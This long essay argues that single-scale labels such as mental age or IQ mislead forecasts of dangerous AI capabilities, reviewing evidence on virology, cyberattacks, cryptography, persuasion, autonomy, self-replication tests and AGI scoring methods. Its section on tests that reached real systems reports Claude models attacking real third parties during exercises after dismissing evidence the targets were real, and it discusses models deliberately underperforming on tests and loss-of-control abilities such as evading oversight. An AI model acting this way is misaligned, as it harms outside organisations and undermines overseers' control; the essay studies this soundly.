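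Coey argued in *On Jaggedness* (May 2026) that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was growing. This is hard to establish, because there is no common unit for comparing an improvement in writing proofs with an improvement in counting mugs. But his conclusion, that AI's average ability will be well past the human level by the time its weakest ability reaches it, requires only that some abilities are already far above that level. Anyone who waits for AI to stop making silly mistakes before calling it human-level will therefore do so very late.

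Coey also has a simple model of work in which output is the product of the quality of each task. Suppose a job has three tasks and a person's quality is 1 on each, for an output of 1. An AI system with qualities of 3, 3 and 0.1 has an output of 0.9, so on a single scale it looks slightly worse than the person. If the person takes over the third task, the output rises to 9. If the job can't be split, the output stays at 0.9 until someone fixes the system's weakness at the third task, where raising the quality from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the output.

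## Why a system's overall level does not date a dangerous capability

In Coey's three-task job, an AI system working alone looked slightly worse than a person, but it became far more productive once a person took over the task it was bad at. People can also fill a system's gaps in harmful work. A system's danger therefore depends on which abilities it has and who can supply the rest, and neither a school age nor an IQ includes that information.

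### A model of needed abilities

Large-scale harm is difficult to cause. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues note in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it. They expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. But the AI system doesn't need to have all of them, because its user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply the ones it lacks.

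A simple model, which is only an illustration, turns this into dates. Suppose that a harmful act needs several abilities, each above some minimum. T₁ is the date when an AI system first passes the minimum for ability 1, T₂ is the date for ability 2, and so on, and later systems keep every ability that earlier ones had. A system acting alone becomes dangerous when the last needed ability arrives:

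date alone = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If a person or a tool supplies some of the abilities, only the others count:

date with help = max(Tᵢ, over the abilities i that nobody else supplies)

Suppose a dangerous act requires three abilities, which AI systems will gain in two, four and nine years. A system could do the act alone in year nine, or in year four with a person who supplies the third ability. Faster progress on the first ability changes neither date. If the person supplies the second ability instead, the system still can't do the act until year nine, because it lacks the third.

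Now take two systems, with scores from 0 to 100 and a minimum of 70 for each ability:

| System | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average | Dangerous alone | Dangerous with a person who supplies ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 75 | 75 | 0 | 50 | no | yes |
| Even | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | no | no |

The even system has the higher average, but only the uneven one is dangerous. A system that has the person's help can be dangerous with an average as low as 47 (from scores of 70, 70 and 0) and harmless with an average of nearly 90 (from 100, 69 and 100). We can tell from the average whether such a system is dangerous only if the average falls outside that range. The range widens when the average includes abilities that the act doesn't need, as a general score always does. With seven such abilities added, it runs from 14 to nearly 97.

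Economists use a similar rule for ordinary work. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), a study of which occupations AI could automate, gives each task the score of its least automatable step, because an average would hide the step that AI can't do. For a whole occupation, it uses a weighted average over tasks, which is reasonable because a system that can do most of a bookkeeper's tasks is still useful. A harmful act that fails unless every step works is more like a single task than an occupation.

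### Childish failures and expert peaks

An AI system can be dangerous even if it fails at things a child can do, so people who judge it by its overall level can wrongly conclude that it is safe. In response to the common argument that nobody need worry while AI can't drive a car or fold clothes, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that a few specific abilities are enough for a catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names three that deserve particular attention: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

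The computer scientist Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning, according to Business Insider. He may have been right about a system that has to take and keep control while people try to stop it, since it would probably need to learn from new situations. But his argument doesn't extend to a person who misuses a system's existing knowledge, because that person can do any learning the task requires.

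A model's childish failure is reassuring only if the harmful act requires the ability the model lacks and nobody else can supply it. Miscounting coffee mugs in a picture is very weak evidence of whether a model can find flaws in software, which mostly requires reading code.

The opposite error is to infer that a system can act independently because it performs at an expert level on one task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes it as easy to control because it has neither autonomy nor breadth. The same document describes a hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be autonomous and highly skilled, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

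The error is more tempting with language models because they can do a much wider range of tasks than AlphaFold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A person with that score would almost certainly have spent years in a laboratory and could probably run a project there, but the model's score implies neither. Some experts argue that a novice with AI help would still face serious obstacles in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. A trained virologist would face fewer of these obstacles but would also gain less from the model's advice, so the consequences of the same peak in capability depend on who uses the model.

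A label such as "PhD-level" or "preschooler" encourages both errors because, applied to a person, it would also indicate their other abilities. Someone with a PhD can usually plan a project and notice when it is going wrong, and a preschooler has no expert skills that an accomplice could exploit.

### Misuse and loss of control

In the simple model, help can't delay the date for any one harmful act, because removing abilities from the list can't make the last one arrive later. But misuse by people doesn't have to come before loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. The two are different acts and need different abilities.

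A malicious person who wants to build a weapon may have the patience, money and physical ability to do it but lack the expert knowledge. A system might not need any knowledge of weapons to escape human control, but it would need other abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans in complex environments and preventing people from regaining control.

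Suppose the expert knowledge arrives in year three, the ability to evade oversight in year five and long-term planning in year six. Misuse then becomes possible in year three and loss of control in year six. If the expert knowledge arrives in year eight instead, loss of control becomes possible first. A forecast of the average level of the three abilities could be the same in both cases.

These dates mark when a system becomes able to do harm, and the harm may come later or never. Misuse also requires a person who wants to do it and can get past the safeguards. Loss of control also requires a system inclined to use its abilities against people's intentions, and surroundings that give it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot, for instance, doesn't usually have access to cloud computers it could copy itself to. People may provide the opportunity on purpose, and the *Singapore Consensus*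 warns that loss of control could follow from a decision to release highly autonomous agents, which would not have to escape.

### Peaks above a rising floor

Morris and colleagues describe two ways unevenness affects risk, one that raises it and one that lowers it. The first is the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field, such as programming, may lack the common sense to use that skill safely. It could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, or do what a malicious user asks. Here the system's weakness does not offset its strength, and may make that strength more dangerous.

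However, a system with very uneven abilities may be unable to carry out a complicated plan across several fields unless people fill its gaps. Morris and colleagues argue that this dependence on people, and the oversight likely to come with it, make autonomous loss of control less likely than with an even system. Toner thinks teams of people and AI, which she calls centaurs, may remain important for a long time, and that this is probably good for methods that try to constrain powerful AI systems from outside.

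An even spread of abilities could be worse than an uneven one. If the successor to the even system in the table gains five points on every ability, it passes all three minimums at once and becomes dangerous both with human help and alone on the same day. The uneven system could spend years being dangerous only when people misuse it, which would give others time to notice and prepare. But a system's need for human help protects much less if the helpers don't know what they are helping with. Shevlane and colleagues mention that a system could get missing abilities from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. A worker who sees only one small task may have no reason to refuse it.

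Morris and colleagues also give the best reason to keep watching a system's general level. They call this level the floor, and the particular abilities that exceed it peaks. They argue that a rising floor makes dangerous peaks more likely, because specialised abilities develop more easily on top of broad competence. Planning a biological attack or a cyberattack also usually takes reasoning, programming and knowledge of the field together, so a higher and smoother floor may be a sign that a system can carry out the whole plan.

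When an act needs several abilities, a modest gain in each can greatly raise the chance that a system has them all. Suppose an act needs ten abilities and a system has an 80% chance of meeting the minimum for each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it has all ten is about 11%. If each chance rises to 95%, that probability becomes about 60%. In practice, AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so both probabilities would probably be higher. There is also some evidence that a system's strongest skills grow out of general progress. Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly trained its Claude Mythos Preview model to exploit software flaws, and that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

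This is a strong argument against ignoring the general level, and saying that intelligence has many dimensions does not rebut a forecaster who points to fast general progress. But although a floor can make a peak more likely, forecasters can't tell from it which peak will come next, or when. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who tracks only the floor could be surprised by the peaks. They also think that a system with a very low floor is unlikely to have much effect on society, even with impressive strengths, because some minimum of memory or planning is probably necessary. So the general level can be a reason to start testing for specific dangers, and a very low level can be a reason to worry less. How closely unevenness tracks real risk is still an open question, which they leave to future experiments.

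### Compensation, retries and moving minimums

Real abilities are less separate than the simple model assumes. A system that is bad at judging distances in a picture but excellent at programming might write a program to measure them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities can be enough for effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. Given such a workflow, the even system, with its three scores of 65, might be dangerous after all.

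The model can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, because a system may pass every minimum separately and still be unable to combine the abilities. Explaining Anthropic's caution about Mythos Preview in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said they had been most concerned by its ability to take an attack all the way from a flaw to a complete result. One way to fix the model is to add coordination to the list of needed abilities, with its own minimum.

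Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 59. A test that allows one attempt would make it look nearly harmless. More computation can also improve results within a single attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview's results on simulated cyberattacks were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

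Retries don't always help. They would not have fixed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions, because the model failed the same questions every time. Retries also require someone to recognise the successful attempt. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, so retries are most useful where a system can practise unobserved.

Human help is also less dependable than the model assumes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who combine an AI system's judgement with their own. In some fields, a system can improve a person's results before it can outperform the person on its own. In others, where the person and the system know much the same things, it may not help until it can outperform them. People who mistake advice that repeats what they already know for new information can even do worse with a weak system than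 without it. The analysis concerns errors of judgement rather than harmful acts, but it suggests that a system with human help will sometimes reach a dangerous capability no earlier than it would alone.

A forecaster's hardest problem is that nobody knows the minimums. Experts disagree about which abilities loss of control would require, and at what level, and the abilities may interact in ways that researchers don't yet understand. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) expects the level at which each ability becomes critical to be difficult to forecast. The minimums also change as society adapts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges a dangerous level of ability by how much a model would add to the tools people already have, and expects to revise such levels over time. For example, if companies that make synthetic DNA screened their orders more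 thoroughly, a would-be attacker would need more skill or more help, which would delay the dangerous date without any change in the AI.

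## The order in which dangerous capabilities have arrived

By late 2026, AI systems had passed tests of several dangerous capabilities. Forecasters had predicted when AI would pass some of these tests or how well it would do, sometimes underestimating it and sometimes overestimating it. A model matched top virologists on a written test more than five years earlier than experts on biological risk had expected. Later in 2025, other forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

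### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, covers laboratory methods and diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Experts correctly answered 21.1% of the 107 that don't. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on this test.

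The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then how that estimate would change in 13 scenarios about AI capabilities and when those capabilities would arrive. In one scenario, AI outscored the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

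The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most respondents expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the researchers then found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

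Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had just risen fivefold. Yet when the same institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median answer to a similar question was still 0.3%. Although the people and the wording were different, passing the test does not seem to have alarmed forecasters as much as the first panel's answers implied it should. One reason may be that nobody knows what the test result means for actual danger. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its own work, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

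The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a more detailed order for abilities within biology and chemistry. Models first beat people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024. A model beat experts at giving written advice on failed experiments in mid-2024, and models could write workable laboratory protocols by the end of that year. They did not beat experts at advice that depended on photographs, such as whether a dish was contaminated, until mid-2025. A trainee would normally learn to recognise a contaminated dish long before writing a protocol that an expert would accept.

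By then the best models scored nearly 90% higher than experts on written troubleshooting, at about 83% compared with the experts' 44%. But the same models still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish, partly because they put the pieces in the wrong order. Mueller and Donoughe similarly report that, in a test, AI agents used protein-design software well but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a task with many steps.

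### Beginners in a laboratory

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt a set of standard molecular biology tasks, with all the necessary materials and minimal instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The main outcome measured was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

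Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. The last column, which Parry and colleagues did not compute, is the difference between the two medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Benefit from AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 |
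| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. Counts that small can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they rule out anything like the 27% the median forecaster expected. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

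Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one as those with only the internet. At that ratio, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34% in the AI group. The institute also says that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. Writing a protocol is closer to what the models do well than carrying one out, which could explain much of the difference from Active Site's trial.

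By mid-2025 a model could match top virologists on written tests, but beginners with AI did no better in the lab than beginners without it. A human virologist with that level of knowledge could usually show a beginner how to do the work.

### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute grades its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need. An apprentice has up to about three years in the profession, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten. This scale of human development, which covers a single profession, has on average predicted the order of AI progress quite well. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later the best models completed half of them, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do any expert task. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports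 that Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert tasks.

The levels overlapped, though. In 2025 the best models could do some work that takes a person ten years to learn but still failed half the tasks set for apprentices, a combination that is rare among human experts.

Expert tasks also test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. The institute therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overcome, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did so a year after a model first completed an expert task, so the ability to combine skills did arrive after the skills themselves, as it would in a person. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only what the model could do against weak defences.

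The pace then increased. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that by February the institute had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Over a year, the November estimate implies that tasks become 2.8 times as long, while the February estimate implies 5.9 times.

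The institute did not offer either trend as a prediction, and it warned that both depend on few models and few long tasks. The pace also depends on how much computation testers allow. But a later version of Mythos Preview gave further evidence of rapid progress. It completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and was the first model to solve a second simulation.

Public warnings followed the same course. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement of June 2026: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the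 company's "critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity, at which it had promised to act. The company at first limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. By December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Limiting access to one company's model delays misuse, but perhaps not for long. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading freely downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier.

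### Weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptographic results drew more on research mathematics than on hacking. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic's researchers found the attacks using Mythos Preview, and neither affected any system in use.

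On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are now moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, a change they had expected to take several more years.

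That earlier schedule was a plan for replacing old cryptography, not a forecast about AI, but it shows how much time two of the best-informed companies thought they had. The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders know only when the discoveries were announced. Anyone who compares forecasts with public results will therefore tend to date such capabilities somewhat too late.

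### Persuasion and acting alone

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, an early attempt to test for several dangers separately. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity skills, and the ability to spread copies of themselves and to reason about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs. Newer measurements show progress in most of these areas, but at different speeds and for different reasons.

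Persuasion has no obvious date of arrival. The UK AI Security Institute measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked with various models. Larger models changed people's minds more, but further training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference than size, and small models with such training could rival much larger ones. A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it more capable in general, and a forecaster who tracks only general capability would miss the change. The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate, partly because they produced many supposed facts.

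AI that is more persuasive in an experiment doesn't necessarily leave people misinformed. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, AI and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. The institute notes that other studies have found more harmful effects. Studying a chatbot that answers voters' questions is also a weaker test of the danger than studying one trained to change votes.

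The institute's tests of autonomy show faster change. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication (a model copying itself onto other computers), the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up a copy and keeping it running.

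Models could deliberately do badly on a test when researchers told them to, which is one way to hide a dangerous capability. But the institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that had reasoned openly about doing this unprompted. It warned that the search could have missed less open cases.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models with strong cyber skills attacked real organisations during tests, some of them after dismissing evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic analysed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). An outside partner had built exercises in which Claude models had to find hidden information on a target computer. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, and they got into third parties' systems.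 Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had a similar name. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was working inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance.

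Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which was about as capable as the research model. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier part of the task, those copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. After the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might be doing real harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

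So the model could often recognise a real system, but its use of that ability failed while it was trying to finish a long task. Anthropic calls the problem misalignment, made up of biased reasoning and recklessness. Its July account was milder and took the models' statements about a simulation more or less at face value. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An assessor who listed only abilities could have rated Mythos 5 well at telling real systems from simulated ones and still missed the danger.

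Most children can tell a game from real life before they start school, and few people learn to break into computers before they can make that distinction. Professional security testers also learn early to check which systems a client has permitted them to attack. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because their instructions contained false information. A person might make the same mistake at first, but would probably stop to ask after finding what looked like a real company's data.

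These failures seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity, although few of those records would have combined an attack exercise with an accidental internet connection. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

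The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* says they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In September 2026 the institute also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Newer models therefore behaved better than older ones at one company and worse at OpenAI, and all had become more capable.

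### Forecasts beside outcomes

The table compares the forecasts and plans with what happened. The last column gives the stage at which a person would usually acquire each ability, and these stages give the order that a mental age or school year would suggest. The order is a rough guide, and none of the forecasters published one for these abilities.

| Domain | Forecast or expectation | Outcome | Stage in a person's life |
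|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, expert questions | AI matches the best virologists after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 | After a doctorate and years of practice |
| Biology, helping beginners | 27% of beginners with AI succeed | 5.2% succeeded, no better than without AI | Graduate school |
| Cyberattacks | Task length doubles every eight months | Every 4.7 months, then faster still | Ten years into a career |
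| Cryptography | Several years to replace older methods | New weaknesses in 2026, replacement due by mid-2027 | Career as a research mathematician |
| Persuasion | Chatbots mislead voters (no date) | More persuasive models, but no worse than web search in one experiment | From early childhood onwards |
| Acting alone | Days of independent work by the end of 2027 | Runs of 10 to 34 hours in 2026 | Adolescence and early adulthood |
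| Telling a real target from a simulated one | No dated forecast | Unreliable in long tasks in 2026 | Before starting school, in its simplest form |

The forecast of when models could act alone comes from Aschenbrenner's list of limits that he expected developers to remove by the end of 2027. The incidents suggest that his timeline was roughly right for how long models could keep working, but they are poor evidence of how well models work unsupervised.

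AI systems did not follow the order in the last column. They could answer virology questions at an expert level before they could measurably help a beginner in the lab, and they contributed to cryptography research while still making dangerous mistakes about whether a target was real. Within cybersecurity, however, capabilities arrived in roughly the order of a human career. Defenders of a single scale can also cite The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reports that the UK institute, like Anthropic, sees cyberattack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress. Someone who predicted fast general progress in 2024 would have been right to expect trouble in cybersecurity, even without knowing which tasks AI systems would master first.

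### How much of the error came from age and IQ labels

There is little direct evidence that a mental age, a school year or an IQ caused any of the errors in the table.

The clearest documented users of such labels are Aschenbrenner, Murati and Altman, and all three expected rapid progress. If a school-age comparison distorted their forecasts, it did not make them complacent about timing. LeCun did treat a low position on a single scale as a sign that danger was far away when he compared AI with a cat, and the argument about AI that can't fold clothes relies on the same inference. But neither argument uses an age or an IQ, or gives a date that anyone could check.

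Officials also use human labels for AI capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that models had far surpassed "PhD-level experts" on some specialised knowledge, and it names its levels of cyber capability after career stages. Both labels refer to tasks in a particular field, and the institute said its findings should not be read as a forecast. It also warned in 2026 that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. These examples don't show that a human comparison led any official to misjudge when a danger would arrive.

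The virology forecast is different. It was badly wrong, but we can't tell whether a mental-age or IQ comparison contributed to the error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a specific test and did not describe AI by an age or an IQ. Some respondents may still have pictured AI as a student with years of training ahead, which would explain their late dates, but so would simply underrating the speed of progress.

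Underestimating the speed of progress is also enough to explain the forecasting error in cybersecurity. The eight-month doubling time came from careful measurements on specific tasks and didn't rely on a general label such as mental age or IQ. Models still exceeded it within months because the trend was accelerating.

Speed can't explain the laboratory forecasts, which were too optimistic about AI. The two errors in biology look like the result of treating AI as a human expert. People who did so would expect AI to take many years to match a top virologist, and to be able to teach a beginner once it did. This is the best indirect evidence that a human scale misled forecasters. However, different people made the two sets of forecasts, and by late 2025 forecasters had repeatedly watched AI beat expectations, so they may just have overcorrected.

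Part of the laboratory error also came from overestimating beginners rather than AI. The median forecast for the group with AI was about 22 points too high. About 5 of those points came from expecting too much of beginners in general, since the forecast for the internet-only group was also too high, and the other 16 or so came from expecting too much of AI. The virologists' median forecast was about 35 points too high, and most of that error, about 23 points, came from overestimating beginners who had no AI. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it was at first. These figures are differences between medians, so they are only approximate.

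A controlled experiment could measure how labels affect forecasts. Researchers could tell one group of forecasters that an AI system is "PhD-level" and give another group the same system's results on a range of tasks. They could then ask both groups when the system or its successors would reach several dangerous capabilities. If the label matters, the forecasts should differ most for abilities that a person with a PhD would have and the system lacks, such as guiding a beginner's hands in a laboratory.

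## Describing an AI system by a profile of abilities

A forecaster who distrusts labels such as "PhD-level" can look instead at a profile of the system's abilities. Whoever draws up a profile has to choose which abilities to include, how to score them, and whether to combine the scores into a single number. In 2025 and 2026, four groups of researchers made these choices very differently.

### Ten domains and a total

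In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard model of human intelligence, which has about 16 broad abilities. They left out physical skills and the sense of touch and arrived at ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. Each domain's 10% is divided into fixed shares for narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2% each.

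The definition comes with descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. A grader might ask the system to summarise the ending of a story it read the day before, or to say which shape matches another after rotation. The grader awards points for each narrow ability and adds them up, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. These are the published scores, in percentage points:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
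|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists settled the list of human abilities before anyone applied it to AI, so a developer can't pass by picking the domains in which its system excels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength, but separates the theory from the later choices of how to adapt the tests to AI and how much weight to give each one. Those choices affect the score. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double, but 50% if the three memory domains did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues chose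 equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

A score can also depend on how the grader runs the test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which their definition illustrates with a card-sorting game where the player has to infer a hidden rule from feedback on each move. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a card-sorting test, and on the easy setting it completed all six rules with 83% accuracy. The results may differ because the tests used different versions of the game, or because Hendrycks and colleagues used GPT-5's "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how long the model reasons.

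The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original table. New scores would probably show large gains in vision, but they could not show any in mathematics. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points there in 2025, so a system that proves famous open conjectures would get the same score.

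### Averages that penalise a zero

GPT-5's total of 57% includes a zero for memory storage, because the model had no appreciable ability to retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero in this domain and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

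Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. A system without lasting memory can reread a long record of its past work, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. They consider such workarounds brittle and doubt that long inputs can replace memory in tasks that take weeks. They may be right, but a workaround that lasts two days could still be enough for misuse.

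Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to combine the ten scores. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. For a system that scores 90 and 10 in two domains, the result is 50 at p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati calculates the average for every p between −1 and 1 and takes the mean of the results. GPT-4's score drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24.

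Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. Much of the evidence for this comes from people. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test. This is weak support, because those percentages depend on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles.

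The stricter measure is also partly arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero however good the other scores were, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using one hundredth instead would give it 39.

Whether a score should severely penalize a weak domain depends on what the score is for. A system with full marks in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would get about 38 on Fourati's measure, the same as a system that scores 38 in every domain. Neither is a good all-round replacement for a person. But the first system has nine abilities at the level of a well-educated adult or better, so a malicious user who could supply the tenth would find it far more useful than the second.

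The choice of average also affects forecasts. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. If both measures kept rising at the same monthly rate as they did over that period, the ordinary total would reach 100% around the start of 2029 and Fourati's measure would do so in 2036. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the seven-year difference comes from the choice of average, since both projections use the same two profiles.

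### A percentile for each faculty

Hendrycks and colleagues decided for themselves what a well-educated adult should be able to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argued that existing efforts lacked robust comparisons with people, and proposed giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI systems.

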